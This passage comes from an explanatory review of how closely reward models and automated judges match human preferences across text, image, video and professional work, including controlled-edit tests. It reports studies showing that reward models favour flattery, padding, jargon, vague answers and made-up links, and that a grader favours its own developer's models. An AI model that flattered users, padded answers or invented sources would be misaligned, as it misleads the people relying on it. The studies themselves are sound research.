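Some of these projects dropped close pairs, which raises the agreement rate, as in the previous section's example. Stiennon and colleagues calculated agreement with researchers after excluding comparisons in which a judge was indifferent. Bai and colleagues removed every comparison that a worker had marked with the weakest level of preference.

Meta's technical report *Llama 2* (2023) breaks down reward model accuracy by how strongly raters preferred the response they chose. Raters marked that response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a category that also covered being unsure). Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The reward models were most accurate when the rater had called the chosen response significantly better, and accuracy declined steadily as the two responses became more alike.

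Errors on weak preferences usually do little harm, so the decline isn't a bad sign. But the strength rating comes from the same person who made the choice. Someone can feel strongly about a preference that few others share, and a test with one rater per pair can't distinguish these cases from those where nearly everyone would agree.

The *Llama 2* comparison also included GPT-4 as a prompted judge, and it did better than all the reward models from outside Meta.

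### Where scores stand now

Some large sets of comparisons now come from users instead of hired raters. On the public website Chatbot Arena, people type in a request, read the responses of two unnamed language models and vote for the one they prefer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) that includes 16,038 of these comparisons, made by 6,120 people and covering 20 of the leading language models of the time. These raters judge responses to their own requests, so they don't have to guess what somebody else meant.

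Leaving ties aside, the best reward model in the original results, Athene-RM-70B, picked the winner 66.6% of the time, while a panel of prompted judges reached 68.6%. Athene was better at ranking the 20 language models than at predicting individual votes, evidently because most of its errors cancelled out over thousands of votes. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the voters' ranking, where 1 would mean the same order.

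*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher scores on the same votes. Its best regular model, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Meta's Llama 3.1, scored 77.3%, and an experimental version scored 79.8%. By the formula from the previous section, a model could be expected to reach 79.8% only if two people would agree on at least 68% of the pairs. OpenAI's contractors agreed more often than that, so the score is plausible. But PPE has only one vote per pair, so it can't show how close 79.8% is to the limit.

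Another model in the family has the same size and training data but starts from Qwen3, a language model by the Chinese company Alibaba. It scored 70.6% on PPE, but Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DualEval*, later tested it on 376 pairs of responses to general everyday requests, all with a clear human winner, and it picked the winner only 59.6% of the time. On the same pairs, a private reward model belonging to LM Arena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, picked the winner 74.2% of the time. LM Arena built that model on a language model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on more than five million human comparisons.

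| Judge | PPE votes | *DualEval*, general requests |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | – |
| Panel of prompted judges | 68.6% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 70.6% | 59.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, experimental | 79.8% | – |
| LM Arena's private model | – | 74.2% |

With 376 pairs, the standard error is about 2.5 points, which is too small for chance to explain the private model's lead or the public model's 11-point drop between the two tests. The private model's score also shows that the new pairs were at least partly predictable. They may have been harder in ways that the public model's training hadn't covered. The public model's PPE score may also have been too high, since Liu and colleagues collected training pairs from more than 40 public sources, and Frick and colleagues had warned that their published votes might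 leak into training data. Such a leak is possible with any old public test, and these results don't establish that it happened here.

The public reward model probably tends to overrate some language models and underrate others. Li and colleagues used each reward model's scores on open-ended requests to rank 18 language models, and compared the rankings with LM Arena's leaderboards, which are based on people's votes. The private model's rankings had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 with the leaderboards. The public model's correlations were 0.51 for coding, 0.54 for mathematics and 0.25 for a mixed group of specialist subjects. Random errors probably don't explain these lower correlations, because averaging over hundreds of requests should have removed most of those errors, as it did for Athene on PPE.

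*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a widely used benchmark, tests correctness rather than agreement with raters, partly because people's preferences are subjective. For most requests, the reward model has to pick the one acceptable response out of four, so guessing is right 25% of the time. A program checks whether a response follows an instruction such as avoiding the letter u, and a response counts as factually accurate if two language models independently classify it as accurate.

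The top score in the paper is 84.1%, from the Skywork model that scored 77.3% on PPE. That score is an average. The model scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic responses but only 66.3% at spotting those that break a precise instruction. The paper's scores are not comparable with rates of agreement with human raters.

*LegalRewardBench* (2026), a current test with 1,331 pairs of responses to legal queries, does report agreement between people. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, or about 67, people agreed with each other about 80% of the time, and they agreed with the benchmark's automatic labels at a similar rate. With a sample this small, the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 70% to 90%. This is precise enough to show that the labels aren't arbitrary, but not to tell whether a reward model that scored 78% would be doing better or worse than a person.

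### Larger models and more comparisons

The early projects found steady gains from scale. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the training data added about 1.1 points of accuracy, and each doubling of the model's size about 1.8. At those rates, closing the 3.6-point gap by which the 6.7B reward model trailed a group of raters would take roughly ten times as many comparisons or a model four times as large. Bai and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern across seven models of up to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the model or the dataset grew by a given factor.

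Larger reward models have continued to score higher. The four Skywork models that start from Qwen3 have 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they scored 65.3%, 67.6%, 69.5% and 70.6% on PPE, a gain of about 1.4 points per doubling in size. The starting model also matters. At 8 billion parameters, the model that started from Llama 3.1 scored almost 7 points higher than the one that started from Qwen3.

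In an experiment with an early version of their collection, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked comparisons from public sources to the training data, but the model did not improve. When they first filtered the comparisons, using human checks and language models guided by human-checked examples, scores kept rising as the data grew. With about 290,000 of the filtered comparisons, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier public model, which had 70 billion parameters.

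They also reversed the labels on comparisons that their filter had rejected and trained on those too. This improved the scores further, which suggests that many of the original public labels were wrong.

In the summary project, by contrast, Stiennon and colleagues found that keeping low-confidence labels worked better than leaving them out, and that dropping the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help. This is probably because they had already filtered in advance, by selecting and coaching the raters. Liu and colleagues instead started with comparisons from dozens of unrelated projects, many of which had used language models as labellers.

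Another of their experiments varied the information and tools given to human checkers. When checkers saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good response to that request should contain, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and language models, following detailed rules for doing so. The same people produced much more useful labels once they could look things up, though the average covers tests of correctness as well as preference, so the gain doesn't only reflect closer agreement with raters.

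### Familiar pairs and single choices

In nearly all of these tests, the held-out pairs come from the same website or pool of language models as the training pairs, and often from the same raters. At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers supplied some 80% of Anthropic's data. A high score therefore shows that a reward model can predict more choices like those it was trained on, but is much weaker evidence of how well it would do on new kinds of requests or responses.

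The results on less familiar material are mixed. The summary model still agreed well with human raters on news articles, though summary length may explain part of the agreement. Anthropic's models trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. A model trained to reward useful answers will score a clear answer to a dangerous question above a refusal. A held-out test of only helpfulness comparisons would not have revealed this problem. Larger models trained on a mixture of both tasks did well on both.

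The other limitation is that the correct answer in these tests is usually whatever one person chose on one occasion. In the summary data, a single rater matched a researcher's choice 72% of the time, and the most common choice among three raters matched it 77% of the time. Researchers who discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time, up from 65 to 80% when they judged separately. Some of that increase may come from politeness or persuasion, but some surely comes from one person pointing out something the other had missed, and the test labels don't include such corrections because they record choices made before any discussion.

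The label also doesn't show whether the rater checked anything. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward honest responses, but they still often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. They could have checked these with one click. A reward model that learns to favour made-up links gains accuracy on a held-out test from comparisons where the rater didn't click.

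## Held-out tests on images, video and professional work

In 2023 tests on images, where people can prefer different pictures without anyone being wrong, reward models matched a person's choice about as often as another person did, or more often. People still do clearly better than reward models on image pairs that experts agree about, and have a smaller lead on finished professional work.

### Predicting a stranger's choice

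In *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues collected choices from people who wanted the pictures for themselves. Users of their web app typed a description, looked at two generated images, and picked one or called a tie. The researchers trained a reward model called PickScore on 583,747 of these choices and tested it on 500 more, each for a description by a different user. The test descriptions were new to the model, but some of the users may also have supplied training choices.

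PickScore scored 70.5% and human experts scored 68.0%, so the researchers called the model's performance superhuman. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues. With 500 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so PickScore's 2.5-point lead could be due to chance. The paper reports a much smaller margin of error for PickScore, but it covers only the variation between three training runs.

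Random guessing scored 56.8% instead of 50%, probably because of how the researchers counted ties. A judge got a full point for matching the user's answer and half a point if only one of them called a tie. A judge that always called a tie would get at least half a point on every pair, and would score 56.8% if users called ties on 13.6% of pairs. PickScore beat random guessing by 13.7 points, and the experts beat it by 11.2.

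Kirstain and colleagues use "superhuman" to mean that PickScore did better than outside experts, not better than the users themselves. Each user had an idea for a picture, and the typed description captured only part of it. Neither the experts nor PickScore had access to the rest, but PickScore had been trained on more than half a million choices that showed what users tend to like.

Suppose 70% of users prefer the more vivid of two portraits. A model that has learned this will pick the vivid one and agree with users 70% of the time. An expert who prefers muted colours, and says so, will agree with them 30% of the time. The expert hasn't made a mistake, because he or she was giving a personal view, not predicting what most users prefer as the model was. A fairer test would show the experts hundreds of earlier choices and pay them to predict the next one.

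The result still matters for the economists' question because these users were choosing between pictures they had asked for. Their choices are therefore close to payoffs, and a model predicted them about as well as a human outsider did. But PickScore gives every user the same score for the same picture. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) tests for individual taste in the Pick-a-Pic data by fitting a reward to each of 631 frequent users and checking it on 50 more of that user's choices.

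### One rater or the average of ten

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators through a labelling company and trained them with written criteria. Their reward model picked the same image as the annotator in 65.1% of 6,399 test comparisons. On 778 other pairs, two annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, and the model agreed with an annotator equally often.

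The paper reports that an annotator matched the majority's choice only 53.9% of the time, which is odd because a majority should be easier to match than a single rater. The researchers may have counted split votes as misses.

*Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) provides a clearer comparison because ten people ranked every group of images in its test set, giving ten choices for each of 15,300 pairs. The raters were contractors with no special training in art. One rater agreed with another 78.1% of the time and with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. The reward model, HPS v2, scored 83.3%. Wu and colleagues also say it outscored a single rater because it had learned people's average preference.

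How good 83.3% is depends on whether the test labels are individual raters' choices or the averaged ranking. If they are individual choices, the model is close to the highest accuracy it could reach, because always following the averaged ranking would match a single rater only 85.0% of the time. If they are the averaged ranking, a single rater does slightly better than the model. Either way, the score is somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the training settings that gave the best accuracy on this same test set.

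Easy pairs help explain why both people and models scored so well here. The images came from nine generators of very different quality, plus real photographs. Raters agreed on 93.1% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but on only 62.1% of those comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CogView2. On the ImageReward test, where all the images came from Stable Diffusion, HPS v2 scored 65.7%.

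### Newer models and clearer pairs

In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) tested a newer reward model on these three collections and one of their own, in which most pairs had 9 to 19 raters.

| Test set | Whose choices | Best 2023 model | HPSv3 | One person against another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | Users of a web app | 70.5% | 72.8% | 68.0% |
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | 65.7% | 66.8% | 65.3% (on other pairs) |
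| Human Preference Score v2 | Contractors | 83.3% | 85.4% | 78.1% |
| HPSv3 | Screened annotators | 65.6% | 76.9% | – |

The new model gained only 1 to 2 points on the older tests, but beat the best 2023 model by 11 points on its own test. Most of that gain seems to come from a better starting model, a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP, the older image model behind PickScore and HPS v2, under the same conditions, it scored only 63.5%.

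The paper also reports 76.5% "convergence" among the annotators, but this can't be an ordinary agreement rate to compare with the model's 76.9%. The paper puts convergence for the Human Preference Score v2 data at 59.9%, whereas Wu and colleagues found that two raters agreed on 78.1% of pairs in their test set.

People judge much more accurately than models on pairs that experts agree about. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* has 1,000 such pairs for each of four tasks, including generating images from text and editing images. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as judges, picked the experts' choice 66 to 75% of the time, compared with more than 90% for people. The human score is high partly because the benchmark leaves out pairs that experts disagreed about. But disagreement between people can't explain the models' errors here, since most experts would reject the output that the model chose.

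The evidence on video is more limited. People scored higher than the best reward model on every type of change in the controlled pairs of *IsoVRBench* (2026), though with only 45 pairs per type. When raters in the same project compared ordinary videos from three generators, they agreed just 59.4% of the time. In a pilot for *VA-Judger* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro matched human choices on 60% of 200 pairs of similar-quality video clips with sound. Two people might not agree much more often on pairs this close.

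### How the method of judging changes the target

A model's accuracy also depends on how researchers ask people for their opinions. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge the same paintings in two ways. They used 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with 50 paintings and five different experts in each. Each expert rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including brush technique and composition, and compared 612 pairs of those paintings on the same criteria.

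The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings. The experts' rankings agreed with each other more when they were based on comparisons (Kendall's W of 0.795) than on ratings (0.697). W is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. On average, an expert's ranking ordered 78.7% of pairs the same way as the group's ranking with comparisons, and 69.4% with ratings. A model that ordered 75% of pairs correctly would therefore do worse than the average expert if the rankings came from comparisons and better if they came from ratings, even though the experts and paintings are the same.

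Ratings agree less than comparisons do, partly because experts use the scale differently, so that one expert's 3 is another's 4. A five-point scale also can't separate 50 paintings very finely. Comparisons still had an advantage when the researchers equalized the number of judgments.

*SoliReward* (2025) reports the opposite result for video. Five annotators agreed 77.33% of the time when they labelled one video at a time and 54.67% when they compared two. Some of this gap comes from the number of possible answers, since the kappas imply that chance alone would produce about 55% agreement on the single labels and 30% on the comparisons. The single labels still did better after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.49 against 0.35. A simple question about one video may be easier to answer consistently than a five-point rating of a painting, so neither result shows that one method is always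 more reliable.

Researchers can also raise agreement by choosing who judges. Ma and colleagues accepted only annotators who matched the answers set by 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 sample pairs. They then trained the model on pairs where confidence among the annotators exceeded 95%, along with choices by users of the image generator Midjourney. The model therefore learned in large part from the taste of people who tend to agree with those artists, on pairs where they also agree with each other.

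Discussion is another way to get a more settled answer. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts discuss five edited versions of an image in real time and agree on a ranking. The researchers had 3,072 image pairs after dropping ties. Compared with independent labelling, discussion improved the rate of full agreement on whether an edit had left the rest of the image alone by 12.12%. Rankings from one pair of experts matched the majority vote of the whole group more than 97% of the time.

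Leading general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 70 to 75% on the rankings the raters agreed on. Discussion should have removed many of the raters' mistakes, so the models probably made most of the remaining errors. Luo and colleagues then trained a specialized reward model on scores from GPT-4.1, with no human comparisons. Its largest version beat GPT-5 when they averaged several of the reward model's scores for each image, which shows that a model can come closer to expert judgment by learning from another model.

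### Comparing professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) applied pairwise comparison to professional work. Professionals in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

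Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. OpenAI's contractors agreed 72.6% of the time on responses to InstructGPT's requests, although they had less expertise and far less to read. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks and the treatment of ties differ. Still, experts evidently often disagree about which piece of work is better, even after an hour of study.

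OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, about 5 percentage points less than a second expert did. The paper describes it as an experimental model, based on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, trained to compare work in the style of professional experts. The grader names a winner or a tie instead of giving each piece of work its own score, so it isn't a reward model in the strict sense.

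Agreement differed from the average depending on which model's work was graded. Both the grader and the second expert agreed with an expert most often on work by weaker models, which is easier to tell apart from a professional's. If experts preferred the professional's work on 85% of tasks, a grader could match them 85% of the time by always picking the professional, without examining the work. This strategy would match experts less often as models improve. Experts already rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the study, as good as or better than the professional's on 47.6% of tasks.

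The grader agreed less with experts when judging work by OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that models often favour their own responses. If that is the cause, the grader has a systematic error that could mislead a company choosing between an OpenAI model and a competitor's.

The grader also can't handle some tasks because it has no internet access, runs only Python code, lacks some fonts, and processes sounds other than speech poorly. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks for such reasons, including three software tasks that needed other programming languages. They still recommend grading by human experts and don't consider the automated grader a full substitute.

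Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, tested prompted judges on another kind of professional work, short data-analysis reports each combining a chart with a written insight. They wrote three sets of instructions for GPT-4o, from lenient to harsh, and compared its rankings with those of four people experienced in data science and visualization. The harsh judge agreed most closely with the human rankings, with a Kendall's τ of 0.55 on one dataset and 0.65 on the other. A τ of 0.55 means the judge and a person put about 78% of pairs in the same order.

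This is a high rate, but it comes from very few reports. Each ranking contained only five, which the researchers chose to span the judge's scores from lowest to highest. Reports that far apart should be easier to rank than the similar drafts an analyst would usually choose between. The researchers also used the same rankings to pick the best of three judges, so the chosen judge would probably do somewhat worse on new reports.

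## Controlled edits: errors that run in one direction

Two outputs in an ordinary comparison usually differ in many ways. If a reward model prefers the longer, friendlier and less accurate of two answers, we can't tell from that choice alone whether length, friendliness or something else caused the error. Researchers therefore edit an output so that only one feature changes, then compare the model's choice between the two versions with people's choices. In these tests, reward models favour padding, jargon and vague answers much more than people do, but favour lists and flattery about as much as people do. They also miss some flaws that almost anyone would notice, such as video scenes playing in the wrong order.

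### How an edit test exposes an error

In the summary project, Stiennon and colleagues asked raters to improve existing summaries with small edits. Other raters, who didn't know which version was the edited one, then chose between the two. Overall, the larger reward model picked the improved version almost as often as people did (83.7% of the time versus 85.6%), but the rates are not as close when the edits are separated by their effect on length.

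| Effect of the edit | People chose the improved version | 6.7B reward model chose it | Model and person made the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter summary | 76.2% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Longer summary | 88.6% | 89.2% | 80.2% |
| All edits | 85.6% | 83.7% | 76.7% |

The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for shortening edits, 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. With either set of figures, the model undervalued improvements that made a summary shorter. This doesn't show in the average because only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary.

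People also chose lengthening edits more often than shortening ones, by 12 points, compared with 23 points for the model. People therefore share about half of the model's preference for length. That half may not be an error, since an edit that lengthens a short summary often supplies a missing fact.

A gap between the two rates doesn't prove an error by itself, because the best predictor would always pick the version most people prefer, and so would pick it more often than people do. A stricter check is how often the model and a person make the same choice. On shortening edits, always picking the improved version would match people's choices about 76% of the time. The reward model matched them only 65.5% of the time, so it was making real errors.

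The researchers also built pairs in which one version was plainly worse. The larger model was good at detecting changes in meaning. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it picked the original 97.4% of the time. It missed other flaws more often. Given a choice between a post's title as the summary and the same title written twice, it picked the single title only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller model usually preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, probably because many of the Reddit posts in its training data ask for advice. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake.

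### How a small lean towards length grows

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three public collections of comparisons. Human raters labelled only one of them, WebGPT, a set of long answers to questions. Of the other two, one took its labels from votes on a technical forum and the other from an automatic procedure. In all three, the preferred output was the longer one only slightly more than half the time.

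The trained models' scores depended on length much more heavily. The correlation between score and length was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for the forum and 0.67 for the automatic labels, where 1 would mean that length fully determined the score. The slight preference for length in the data doesn't seem to justify correlations this strong, though some of the effect may be legitimate, because a longer answer can contain more information. The models probably rely on length because it is easy to detect, while accuracy and relevance are hard to detect. A model that can't tell which answer is more accurate can still gain a small advantage by favoring the longer one, and it will do so on nearly every pair.

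### Padding, lists, jargon and vagueness

Editing an answer can separate the effect of length from that of the information that comes with it, which a correlation can't do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length and four features of style. For each one, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The test compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. In the jargon version, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" became a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

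For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice was used. The researchers judged the vague answers themselves because the questions were technical. They then tested four reward models, all trained on an earlier collection of comparisons from the Skywork project.

| Feature added to the answer | Reward models chose that version | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 60.1% | 33.7% |
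| List format | 89.5% | About as often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

With about 100 pairs per feature, the standard error on people's rates is at most 5 points, so chance can't explain the 26-point gaps for padding and jargon. On padding, the models and people had opposite preferences. The result for vagueness is a little harder to interpret. In the paper's example, the vague answer also uses a series of headed points, so the models may have scored it higher partly because of its layout.

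To see where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training comparisons. When only one of the two responses was a list, the list won 65.5% of the time. The people in the edit tests also liked lists, and the models' choices differed from theirs on only 12.6% of those pairs. The models seem to have learned this preference from the raters without strengthening it much.

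Jargon is different. In the training sample, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. Yet people rejected jargon in about four out of five edited pairs. In natural answers, technical terms often come from a writer who knows the subject, and raters may have been rewarding that knowledge. The edits added only the terms. A model that had learned to associate technical terms with good answers would still score the edited answers higher. That would be an error, even though the raters' original choices were sensible. Some of the gap could also come from differences in taste, because different people labelled the training data and judged the edited pairs.

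### Flattery

The four reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did. Three general models prompted to act as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose them 75 to 85% of the time, so only the general models added an error on this feature.

The reward models still disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the flattery pairs. Much of that disagreement probably comes from the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report that the majority's share of the three votes averaged 74.1%, about the 75% that coin tosses would give. So nobody could have predicted the majority on individual pairs very well, although the overall rate of about 50% is informative.

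Reward models may only match raters' liking for flattery, so it matters how much raters like it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that a rater chose a response, other things being equal. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about the same as Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model.

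No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised the chance of winning. However, this analysis doesn't distinguish flattering a user from agreeing with one who is right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made the distinction by having a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. They applied this to the Anthropic comparisons, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. The last three columns give the share of pairs in which the chosen response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

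| Collection | Chosen response agreed more | Chosen response agreed less | Difference, all claims | Difference, valid factual claims | Difference, invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the Anthropic data, raters favoured agreement much more when the user was right than when the user had made an invalid moral claim. Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured the opposite. They were judging replies to their own messages, so they may have enjoyed being told that they were right, but the difference could also come from the topics and instructions, which varied between the two collections. These results show that some groups of raters teach models to flatter on some kinds of claim, not that raters do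 so in general.

A reward model could also learn to favor flattery even if the raters don't. If most users' claims in the training data are true, the better response will usually be the one that agrees with the user, and the model may learn to reward agreement even when the claim is false. The same mechanism probably explains the bias toward jargon.

Flattery may even predate the comparisons, because a reward model starts as a language model already trained on other text. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues used three measures of flattery to test three families of open language models at each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. These results weaken the case for blaming flattery entirely on raters,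 but they don't show directly that reward models inherit it, because the study tested only chatbots, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

### Confident falsehoods and honest ignorance

The reward model of Bai and colleagues preferred misleading answers to honest admissions of ignorance on three pairs, but these pairs are not controlled edits. The two answers about US presidential elections differ in length, detail and effort as well as honesty, so the model may have been rewarding the attempt to help. A cleaner test would pair the long answer with a copy that corrects only the number of electors.

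It is also unclear how much of this error came from the raters. Anthropic's crowdworkers often didn't check links, so their choices did little to train the model to penalize unfounded claims. But Bai and colleagues think the model may have made such a large error on the misleading election answer because it was unlike the text the model had trained on. If so, at least some of the error came from the model, but three pairs are too few to be sure.

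Sharma and colleagues tested this more directly by offering people and reward models a choice between a response that corrected a user's mistaken belief and a well-written one that confirmed it. Both usually preferred the correction but sometimes chose the falsehood. Models and people therefore share at least part of this weakness, and a test that treats people's choices as correct will miss the shared part.

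### Single words and concepts

When two sentences differ by only one word, very little else can explain a difference in their scores. Bai and colleagues used this method to look for gender bias, with sentences such as "The CEO was a lady". They combined 76 occupations with 12 matched pairs of words, such as "mother" and "father". Scores varied at least as much between words for the same gender as between words for different genders, so they found no substantial bias.

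In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten public reward models, nine of them from the top 20 on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model's highest-scoring answers included "love" and "wonder", while another model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest.

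The researchers compared the reward models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors see two items from Wikipedia and say which they rank higher. The site had collected 1.8 million choices from 12,515 people on about 7,500 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept. The correlation between the models' rankings and the visitors' (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.29 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. A τ of 0.29 means a model and the visitors put about 65% of pairs in the same order.

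Christian and colleagues warn that the models and the people didn't do identical tasks. The website's visitors saw images with the items and could answer according to personal taste, and they weren't a representative sample of the public. These differences could lower the correlation even if the models had learned people's values well. The models agreed more with each other (average τ of 0.55) than with people, so many of their differences from the human ranking run in the same direction. That could be because the models share errors, or because all ten answered the same written question.

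Some of the differences are hard to attribute to the images. Visitors ranked "Black people" at about 203, while the average rank across the models was about 6,591. For "Human sexual activity", the ranks were 45 and 5,913. The researchers suggest that such terms appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training responses, so models learn to give the terms themselves low scores. If so, raters rejected hostile or explicit text, and the prejudice against the terms themselves arose in the models.

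Most of the models also scored common words higher than rare ones, a pattern that can't easily have come from raters. Positive words tend to be common, so the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was. The effect remained in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect it comes from the language models that developers turned into reward models, since those had learned to predict which words are likely.

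One-word answers are an unusual test for models trained on full responses. A term's low rank here doesn't show how a model would score a thoughtful paragraph containing it.

### The order of events in a video

*IsoVRBench* starts with a generated video clip and spoils one property, so the original should always win. Some edits cut the clip into six segments and rearrange them, or make it stutter by holding frames still. Others change an attribute in the written prompt, reduce the computation spent on the picture, or have a weaker generator make the clip. That last group changes several properties at once, so those pairs are closer to ordinary comparisons. Each of the eight edits has 1,000 pairs.

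People picked the original 96.4% of the time, compared with 73.3% for VideoReward, the best of nine reward models. People did better on every edit, though the smallest gap (84% against 80.5%, for clips made with less computation) could be due to chance.

When shown rearranged clips, people chose the original all 45 times, while VideoReward chose it 60.8% of the time and six of the other models did no better than guessing. Giving VideoReward more frames raised its score to 66.1%, but most other models improved little or got worse with more frames. On stuttering clips, VideoScore v1.1 picked the smooth original 34.9% of the time. Ties count as errors in this test, but a score that low suggests the model tended to rate the stuttering version higher.

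The models probably ignore the order of events because ordinary comparisons did little to teach it. Raters can't have taught them to ignore it, since people notice it every time. Videos from different generators differ in so many obvious ways that a model can often pick the preferred video from the look of the frames, without using their order. On GenAI-Bench, a widely used test, a predictor given only the generator that made each video would get 74.1% of the labels right. A reward model's rank on such tests did not predict whether it could tell a rearranged clip from the original.

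### Attempts to remove the errors

An obvious way to correct a bias towards longer outputs is to balance the training data so that they win no more often than shorter ones. Singhal and colleagues tried this and data augmentation, which adds artificial comparisons to the training set. Each cell gives the model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between its scores and output length.

| Training data | WebGPT (human raters) | Technical forum | Automatic labels |
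|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Augmented | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation in two of the three collections, but accuracy on WebGPT fell almost to chance. Without length to rely on, the WebGPT model had apparently learned very little about what makes an answer good, though balancing may also have left it with too few useful comparisons. Augmentation worked better, roughly halving the correlation on WebGPT and lowering it by about a third on the other two, with no loss of accuracy.

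Bharadwaj and colleagues used edited answers for training as well as testing. They took pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing response, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the winner. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often the models chose it | Change in disagreement with people |
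|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Padding | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List format | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

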